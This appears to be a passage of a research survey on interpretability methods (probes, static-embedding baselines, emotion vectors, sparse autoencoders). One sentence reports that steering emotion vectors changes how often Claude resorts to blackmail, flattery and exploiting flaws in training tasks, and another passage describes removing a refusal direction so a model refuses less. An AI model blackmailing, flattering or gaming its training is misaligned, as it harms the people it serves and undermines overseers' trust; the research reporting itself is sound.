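The model's mistakes fit this account. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 68% when the sum was between 13 and 24, and 31% when it was higher. On a circle, counting four months from November should be no harder than counting four months from January. Patching showed that for some questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it to a month.

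Karkada and colleagues cite both studies as examples of models that use wave-like structure. The models do use the waves that carry the sum, but Karkada and colleagues' theory of the months predicts a wave with a period of 12. Engels's interventions show that models read the month from the plane of the circle, and Feucht's show that one model then adds without using the circular order. This resembles Chughtai and Bushnaq's curve example, in which the model uses x and y but not the relation between them.

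The finding covers one model and only questions that count forward. Feucht and colleagues also didn't analyse how the model converts 14 to February. The circle is present in the layers after the addition, so the model might use it for this conversion. The weekday results are messier, because the model seems to use 5 for Monday in some experiments, which the researchers have no good explanation for.

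### Between Monday and Tuesday

The model may also use the circle to represent times between the named days. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does, and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved activations around it at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, so the ring behaved more like seven separate states than a continuous variable.

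They then gave the model sentences that named a day and an hour. The differences between hours lay almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, changing the hour moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved activations about as far as the hour did.

To test whether the model used this small shift, Gupta and colleagues took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day along the ring. The predicted hour barely changed. When they moved it the same distance along the part of the late–early difference that lies outside the ring, the prediction changed by one to two hours. The model represents and uses the time of day, but not through positions on the ring. The researchers' curve fitting produced the smooth line between Monday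 and Tuesday.

### A curve that the model does use

To accurately predict text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

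The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variance. So the model doesn't store the count as a position along a single direction, even though a linear probe recovered it with an R² of 0.985.

The curve's ripples have much the same mathematical cause as the faster waves in the months' components. Activations must be similar for nearby counts and different for distant ones, and fitting this pattern into a few dimensions makes the curve bend back on itself. The evidence that the model uses the curve comes from interventions and from tracing which parts of the model read it.

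Removing the subspace that contains the curve had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In another experiment, the researchers took a line that had reached 42 characters and replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different character count. This changed where the model predicted the line would break.

They also found attention heads that use the curve. An attention head compares two positions by taking a dot product of vectors computed from their activations. These heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that it lines up, with a fixed offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The dot product is then large when the number of characters left on the line falls within a particular range. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate. The model represents this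 estimate and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

This evidence goes further than the evidence for the month circle because it includes the operation that uses the shape. If the counts were scrambled along the curve, no single rotation would line up every count with the right width.

The way the model obtains the character count also makes it less likely that the curve goes unused. No word in the text gives the number of characters in the line, so the model has to add up the lengths of the tokens, and many attention heads contribute to the sum. Hermann and Lampinen's small networks likewise computed a hard feature only when they relied on it.

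A pattern may also become useful during training. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to predict line breaks. Removing the subspace for the character count has no effect early in training, but has a larger effect as the curve forms.

### What a statistical origin implies

Word counts alone predict the circle of months, so it would appear whether a model does calendar arithmetic by rotation, adds in base 10, or can't do the arithmetic at all.

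A model can use a circle that comes from word counts. Word2vec, for example, estimates how strongly "December" and "ski" are associated by taking the dot product of their vectors, and the circle makes that dot product larger when the two words belong to the same season. Without the circle, the model would make worse predictions about seasonal words.

Tracking the season is similarly useful to a language model, since "December" makes "snow" more likely later in the sentence. GPT-2 may well use its circle for this, even though it fails at the arithmetic. To check, one could remove the plane of the circle from GPT-2's activations and measure how much worse it predicts seasonal words in ordinary text.

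## How much of what a probe decodes was already in the words?

If a probe can recover a city's location from a language model's activations, the model may have computed the location, or the information may already have been in the words of the city's name. To help separate these possibilities, researchers train a baseline probe of the same kind on the same examples, but with representations produced without the computation in question. They credit the model's computation only with the difference between the two scores.

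The meaning of the difference depends on the baseline. A network with random weights lacks everything that training adds. Static word embeddings contain learned information about which words occur together, but they involve no processing of a new sentence. If a probe does as well on static embeddings as on a model's activations, its score is no evidence that the model's layers computed anything, though training may still have put the information into the model.

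### Probes that memorise

A probe can also get a high score by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in ELMo, an older language model. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence from 45 possible labels. For comparison, they made up a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. No fact about language predicts such labels, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined

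selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was much better at memorising the random labels, which may explain its 0.1-point advantage on the real task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that these control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is a lookup table.

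Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

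A selective part-of-speech probe may still be relying on word identity, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, which is reasonable if "encode" means only that the information is present. *Beyond Decodability* used an encoding probe and found that grammatical labels and static word embeddings each explained something about the activations that the other did not.

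### A map of the world in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models learn only "superficial statistics" or more coherent representations of the real world, and reported evidence for the latter. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Meta's Llama-2 models, then trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token of each name to predict the place's coordinates or the person's year of death.

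On names outside the training set, probes on the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for coordinates and 0.84 for year of death. Probes on the smallest one, Llama-2-7B, reached 0.88 and 0.79. A more flexible probe improved these scores very little.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own result. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, active when a place is in that country. A probe could give the France direction a latitude weight of 46 and the Kenya direction a latitude weight of 0, and set longitude weights the same way. It would then put each place at the centre of its country. The output would look like a map, but the coordinates would come from the probe's weights, and the model would only represent which country each place is in.

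To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position, so guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others, but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, but noted that a hierarchy of groups could give the same result, because a probe could still place a missing country by its region.

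### The same probes on static embeddings

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis without a language model. He replaced each name with the average of its words' static embeddings and kept everything else the same, including the split into training and test names. With GloVe, a widely used set, the probe reached an R² of about 0.50 for coordinates and for year of death. With fastText, the best set, it reached 0.59 for coordinates and 0.57 for year of death.

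These vectors contain information about place because people write about nearby places in similar words. Vectors for places farther east were closer to those for British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt", while vectors for places farther west were closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Karkada and colleagues' theory explains how a linear probe can compute a coordinate from associations like these.

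Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two places that share a name, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which provides a static vector for each Wikipedia article. An article's vector comes from the words around links to it and from the other articles it shares links with. These vectors were available for 89% of the places and 63% of the people, and the table compares every method on those items only.

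| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
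| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match the R² of Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, for coordinates, and their R² for year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's. But Pythia's median distance error for coordinates is half that of the article vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted to be on the wrong continent can outweigh many accurate predictions. Pythia apparently puts most places closer to their true positions but makes some very large mistakes.

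The article vectors also have two advantages. Each is already tied to a specific place or person, while a language model has to work out which one a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the main source of the place names. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's accuracy once the referent is known.

The layers of Llama-2-7B do improve the probe's results. A probe on the average of the model's input embeddings for all the tokens in a name scores only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude on the test places that GloVe covers, while a probe on the layer Barenholtz selected scores 0.88 for both. By the baseline's logic, that difference comes from the model's processing, but it is harder to say what the difference consists of.

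### Countries and centuries

About 96% of the variance in latitude across all the places is between countries, as is 97% of the variance in longitude. Guessing the average position of each place's country would therefore give an R² of about 0.96, which is higher than the score for Llama-2-7B. Knowing where places lie within their countries could add at most about 0.04. For years of death, 99.6% of the variance is between centuries. We therefore can't tell from a high R² on these datasets whether a probe has found a map or timeline or only a list of groups.

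Barenholtz therefore subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, and measured the correlation between the remainders. A probe that decoded only the country would score 0.

| Input to the probe | Within-country correlation, latitude | Within-country correlation, longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.35 | 0.23 |

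Llama-2-7B does best, but its predictions within countries are noisy. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the correct country, the model's R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Within centuries, no method's correlation with year of death exceeded 0.14. Barenholtz concludes that the models' advantage lies mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations would also improve.

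Another experiment suggests that the activations contain more detail than this. For each country, Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country membership could predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. The within-country correlations rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2-7B, and to 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia. The original probe probably missed this detail because it minimised total error, almost all of which lies between countries. Removing what GloVe could predict beyond country membership lowered Llama's correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of the local detail therefore isn't linearly available in GloVe, though richer associations might still supply it, since towns in the same region share rivers, roads and local newspapers, and people mention them together.

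Barenholtz also held out whole continents. R² fell below zero for every method, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when the places were split at random. With the Americas held out, the median longitude error was 152 degrees.

This is evidence against a simple map that a linear probe can extend to any part of the world, but the test is demanding. A model could represent places as points on a globe, where longitude is not a linear function of position. A linear probe that worked well for Europe, Africa and Asia would then fail for the Americas. Gurnee and Tegmark's test was easier because a held-out country still has neighbours in the training data.

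The language models did a little better with dates. When Barenholtz held out one block of death years at a time, the R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, 0.11 for Pythia and below zero for all the static vectors tested. The models' advantage can't come only from recognising centuries in the probe's training data.

### Removing what the words can predict

Two representations might support equally good probes by containing different information. To find out how much they share, Barenholtz fitted a linear map B that predicts the activations A from the static embeddings S of the same names. This splits the activations into two parts:

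A = SB + (A − SB)

The part in brackets is what the static embeddings can't predict linearly. The predictable part accounted for a third or less of the variance in the activations, but removing it made the probes much worse. For coordinates, the R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 in Llama-2-7B, depending on which static embeddings Barenholtz used. For year of death, it fell from 0.78 to about 0.3. The R² barely changed when Barenholtz removed the same amount of variance along random directions, or repeated the procedure with each static vector assigned to the wrong name.

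So the probes rely largely on structure that the activations share with static embeddings, but much of that structure is country and century membership. When Barenholtz removed only the part of the activations that country or century could predict, the R² fell to 0.01 or less. This drop was almost inevitable, because country and century account for nearly all of the variance in the coordinates and dates.

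### Pain and emotion

The same question applies to claims about internal states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported in 2026 that 25 language models have a "pain axis", a direction that separates descriptions of pain from other sentences. Their examples include "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" for pain and "The footsteps behind me get closer. I feel:" for fear. The direction is the average activation for pain sentences minus the average for control sentences, after removing the components along which the controls vary most.

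Barenholtz built the same direction from averaged static embeddings. It separated pain from control sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The language models reached 0.91 to 1.00. An earlier check based on keywords and other surface features had reached 0.73 at best, and its reviewers concluded that the separation was not lexical, but the check evidently missed much of what the words convey.

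The language models were clearly better than the static direction at telling pain from intense positive experiences. Tagliabue and colleagues report that every language model separated the two, while the static direction scored only 0.66 to 0.71. A direction built from averaged word vectors may therefore partly measure intensity, which is a plausible error for a method that ignores word order.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made a broader claim about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, interpreting vectors in its activations as broad concepts of emotions that apply across many contexts. They had Claude write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate". To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and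 removed some components derived from emotionally neutral text.

The instructions barred Claude from using the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so that the vectors would reflect more than the word itself. The stories could still use other words associated with the emotion. For example, one story about desperation describes a man who has lost his job and his wife and is facing arrest, and people who write about desperation use many of the same words.

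The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same instructions and a different model. Directions built from static embeddings separated each emotion from the other 11 with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, on topics absent from the training stories. Accuracy at choosing the right emotion out of 12 was 41% to 51%, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Directions made from the emotion words' own vectors, without any stories, had an accuracy of 28% to 33%.

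The same approach worked on Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or synonym reduced the average AUC by only about 0.01, so banning the word is a weak control. The experiment doesn't show how much better Claude would do, because there is no score for Claude on the same stories.

### Evidence that averaged words cannot provide

Sofroniew and colleagues also varied the emotional meaning of a prompt while keeping almost all the words fixed. In one template, the user says "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and X ranges from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The activations along the emotion vectors changed with the dose. No number is frightening on its own, so the model has to combine the number with the drug and the unit. Averaged word vectors can't do this, and Barenholtz accepts that the static baseline doesn't address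 this case.

As with Hermann and Lampinen's hard features, this makes it more plausible that the model uses what the probe detects. The direct evidence comes from steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs.

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, then used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher the more strongly they activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71), and lower the more strongly they activated the "hostile" one (r = −0.74). These are only correlations, and similar ones might well appear with static embeddings.

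The researchers then added emotion vectors to the activations for half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, a vector's correlation with the original scores predicted the effect of adding it (r = 0.85). They also report that the vectors affect how often Claude resorts to blackmail, flattery and exploiting flaws in its training tasks.

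A static baseline can't reproduce this, because a table of word vectors has no behaviour to change. The experiment shows that later layers respond to these directions. It is weaker evidence about how much the directions matter in ordinary use, because the added vectors were large, each half as long as a typical activation.

Sofroniew and colleagues call the phenomenon "functional emotions" but say this does not imply subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a reply, disputes how closely it resembles emotion even in function. Emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and the reply finds no such effect in the evidence from Claude. Both sides accept that the vectors influence the output, and their dispute is about the label.

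### Coordinates from an untrained network

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that meaningful patterns in activations should not surprise anyone. They took some of Gurnee and Tegmark's places and fed a description of each into a small network with random weights. The inputs included noisy coordinates, calculated as

0.5 × coordinate + 0.5 × noise

along with many irrelevant random numbers. Without training the network, they fitted a linear probe to its hidden layer. The probe's predictions for new places formed a rough but recognisable map.

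This is a clear case of structure passing through a network that has learned nothing. But the comparison with Llama-2 favors the random network, because its inputs practically contained the answer. The noise had a standard deviation of at most 5 degrees, far less than the distances between continents. Llama-2 receives only token numbers, which carry no information about geography until training gives them meaningful embeddings. The demonstration shows that a probe can recover a map from a network that has no world model, but it doesn't explain how the information got into Llama-2, for which the static embeddings are a better guide.

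### Probes that detect their own dataset

Researchers sometimes introduce the shortcut when they assemble the data. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The questions came from three benchmarks, one each for applying rules, generalising from patterns and choosing the best explanation. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

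But each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have been detecting the benchmark. A probe for the benchmark also scored 100%, because the two sets of labels were identical. One benchmark offered two possible answers per question, and the other two offered four. The two with four answers were still almost perfectly separable from each other, presumably because their topics and vocabulary also differed.

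The probe's accuracy started near chance and rose through the layers, a pattern that has a simpler explanation than reasoning. The prompts all ended with the same words, so the last position at first contained nothing about the question. Attention had to bring that information in from earlier positions, and it would have brought in information about the benchmark in the same way.

Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations everything that the benchmark's identity, the number of options and the length of the response could linearly predict. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from the format. This conclusion is too strong because the benchmark's identity is equivalent to the reasoning label, so removing it would bring a linear probe down to chance even if the model did have three separate ways of reasoning. They acknowledge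 that the procedure may remove genuine signal. A better test for distinguishing the two explanations would use different types of reasoning within one benchmark, with the same format and similar vocabulary.

### Available from words, and still used

If a probe on static word vectors decodes a property well, decoding it from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model computed it, but the model may still use the property. Llama-2 could contain the same geographical information as a table of word vectors and still rely on it when processing text about travel. Static embeddings also reproduce the circle of months, and interventions show that some language models use that circle to determine the month.

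Gurnee and Tegmark have some evidence that the model uses the information about space and time that their probes decode. They looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe and found one in Llama-2-7B whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", then fixed the neuron's activation at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted.

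They also set individual neurons to zero and looked for the words in Wikipedia articles that became hardest to predict. For one "space neuron", these included "Europe" at the end of a phrase about one of the oldest cities in Europe. The loss on that word rose by 1.68, so the model gave it about a fifth of its previous probability.

The other examples make the neurons' labels less certain. The largest effects for another space neuron were mostly on climate classifications and temperatures. For the "time neurons", many were on the titles of songs and albums, where a date isn't obviously relevant. The examples are the ten most affected passages for each neuron, so they don't show its average effect. The model uses these neurons, but it might use them as much for recognising climates or pop music as for locating things in space and time.

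## What do sparse autoencoders find in a model that has learned nothing?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains without labels, so it can't memorise them as a flexible probe can. People describe its latents after training, and if a description predicts which other texts activate the latent, they tend to conclude that the SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues tested this inference on transformers with random weights.

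### The same model, trained and random

They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at "step 0", with the random weights it had before training
- a re-randomised model, with Gaussian noise in place of every weight, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
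- a re-randomised model that kept its trained embeddings
- a control that kept all its trained weights but received a new random vector for every token in place of the embedding

The word "papers" has the same embedding wherever it appears in the first four versions, but a different one each time in the control. The control's layers therefore receive no information about which words are in the text.

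A separate language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each latent. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to predict whether the marked tokens were the ones that had activated the latent. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each SAE this way and reported the AUROC.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions scored relatively badly in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The SAEs also reconstructed trained and random activations about equally well. Another common measure is how much worse a model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. This measure is meaningless for a random model, which predicts badly either way.

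A high average score therefore doesn't show that training created the structure behind the latents. The score still depends on information in the activations, because descriptions fail in the control, where the activations contain no information about the text. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in randomly initialized ones. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the current title makes a narrower claim about the metrics.

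### Latents for single words

The random models' latents are easy to describe because many of them respond to one word. In the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent at layer 12 was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another was active on "papers" in texts about sandpaper, essays and vehicle documents. A sparse autoencoder can find latents like these in a random network because the residual stream carries each word's embedding forward. In the trained model, by contrast, a latent at layer 8 was active on both "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

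To measure this difference, let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, across the texts that activate it most. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the average entropy rose from early layers to late ones. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise.

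Latents can have high entropy even when a model has learned nothing. The control's latents had consistently high entropy because they responded to unrelated tokens that happened to receive similar noise. In the random models, latents that responded to a wider range of tokens also tended to have worse descriptions. The trained model was the exception. Some of its latents responded to many different tokens and still had descriptions that predicted their activity, which makes them the best candidates for learned structure.

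### Does the sparsity come from the text or the network?

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why SAEs work so well on random networks. The first is that text already combines many features, with few present at once, and that random weights preserve this structure. The second is that random networks make their inputs sparser, or create sparse structure where there was none.

They tested both on artificial data, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five features active at a time. SAEs needed fewer active latents to reconstruct this data than to reconstruct Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. When they passed both datasets through a small MLP with random weights, the difference almost disappeared. The MLP's outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs were noise. GloVe word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

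Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a transformer. Sparsity that the network creates could explain good reconstruction, but it can't fully explain good descriptions, because a description of the text can predict a latent's activity only if the latent depends on something in the text.

### Random baselines that fail clearly

Random transformers do much worse in two other experiments. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared trained and random versions of a one-layer transformer. Here the automated scores did differ between the two. The random version had many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", and others that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text. The researchers could not find sensible descriptions for the second group.

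Heap and colleagues saw something similar when they looked at individual latents in larger models. The two papers differ mainly in their average scores, which depend on how many single-word latents an SAE has and how easy those latents are to describe.

In the other experiment, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models that play board games, including chess (*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*). Researchers can check latents against known facts about a chess position, such as whether there is a knight on f3. The SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from the trained chess models than from random ones.

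Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts tend to be rare and match its sparse structure. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare. The amount of computation probably matters too, as with Hermann and Lampinen's hard features. A chess model has to work out the board position from the whole list of moves, while a language model can identify the word "papers" from one token.

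A random transformer is therefore a good test of whether a latent's structure requires training. It can't show whether the model uses the latent, because training also creates unused structure, such as the nine unused directions in the x² example.

### A random dictionary for a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness in the SAE instead of the language model. An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder holds the directions d₁, d₂, … that rebuild the activation. The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three restrictions:

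- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

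Korznikov and colleagues report that these versions score close to a fully trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. This suggests that an SAE can score well without discovering the right directions.

The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can use a latent's description to tell passages that activate the latent from passages that don't. The probing test selects the single latent that best separates examples with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, then trains a probe on that latent alone. Guessing would score 0.5 on either test.

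The goal of causal editing is to change one fact without affecting others. The researchers take the activation for "Paris", replace some of its latents' values with those from "Tokyo", and check whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. A trained mask determines which latents they replace. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

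The headline figures take the best restricted version for each test. No single version achieves all of them, as the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

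The restrictions also affect different tests. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so high scores on these tests are less surprising. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. The probing score also fell, though it stayed well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

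Causal editing does depend on the decoder, and the frozen decoder scored only 0.55 on it. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because every other fact would stay the same. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, every version, including the fully trained SAE, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. Those scores may be close only because none of the edits worked well.

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

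The soft-frozen decoder produced the best causal editing score, so it matters how much it can learn. At the limit of the restriction, each direction has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6l

where r is its random starting direction and l is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose l. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size, so a soft-frozen direction with a similarity of 0.6 to some useful direction has learned a great deal.

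Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting direction has a negligible chance of lying within 0.8 of any given feature. They infer that tiny adjustments must explain the results, but a direction can be useful without being that close to a feature.

They also tried a limit of 0.95, which shrinks the learned part from 0.6 to about 0.31. This version explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.68 on causal editing, compared with 43% and 0.56 for completely frozen directions from the same kind of random start. So even a fairly small learned part made a large difference to both. It didn't help with probing, where the restricted directions scored 0.64 and the completely frozen ones scored 0.67.

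"Match" is also too strong for the overall comparison. Across both models and three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for probing, and in 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The experiment still undermines a common argument for SAEs. A latent can have a convincing description even when its direction is mostly random, so the description is little evidence that the direction is one of the model's variables. The experiment doesn't test whether the activations contain learned structure, because every version was trained on activations from a trained model.

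### Good reconstruction from the wrong dictionary

The true features of real activations are unknown, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct target for how many should be active. They counted a true direction as recovered if the dictionary contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.8.

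When some features were much more common than others, as they seem to be in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all belonging to the most common features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each example, recovered 43%.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, a related design that fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch, recovered 3 of 3,200 directions while explaining about 67% of the variance.

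Reconstruction alone therefore can't prove that an SAE has found the right directions. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different combinations come close to the same activation. The artificial features occur independently, unlike features in real text, so the recovery rates may not apply to language models. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where restricted TopK SAEs again came close to the fully trained one.

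### The same model with different text

An SAE that recovers mostly common features will depend on the text it is trained on. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two SAEs on the same layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training data. One was trained on the Pile, a large general collection of text, and the other on conversations with chatbots.

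They tested both on the model's "refusal direction", the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Removing this direction makes the model refuse less often, which is evidence that the model uses it. An SAE that lists the model's features should therefore be able to describe it with a few latents.

A single latent from the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction at least as well as 32 latents from the Pile SAE. The two chat latents that contributed most to the approximation were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The two Pile latents that contributed most were active at the end of the assistant's replies and on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. Removing the best chat latent was slightly more effective at preventing refusals than removing the refusal direction itself.

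Each SAE explained about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text, so someone who checked only reconstruction quality would not have noticed what the Pile SAE was missing.

Kissane and colleagues then trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. The SAE trained on the base model's activations from chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more for this direction than the choice of model.

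A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the corresponding feature. The result comes from one small model, with one SAE for each combination of model and text, and the researchers call it preliminary. A much larger dictionary might find the refusal direction even in general text.

### The same text with a different random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average similarity between partners. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

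About 30% of the latents were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model and found that about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Latents that appeared under more seeds usually had better descriptions, but some unmatched latents had good descriptions too. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in another SAE was almost unrelated to it. So a latent with a good description may not appear again in a second training run.

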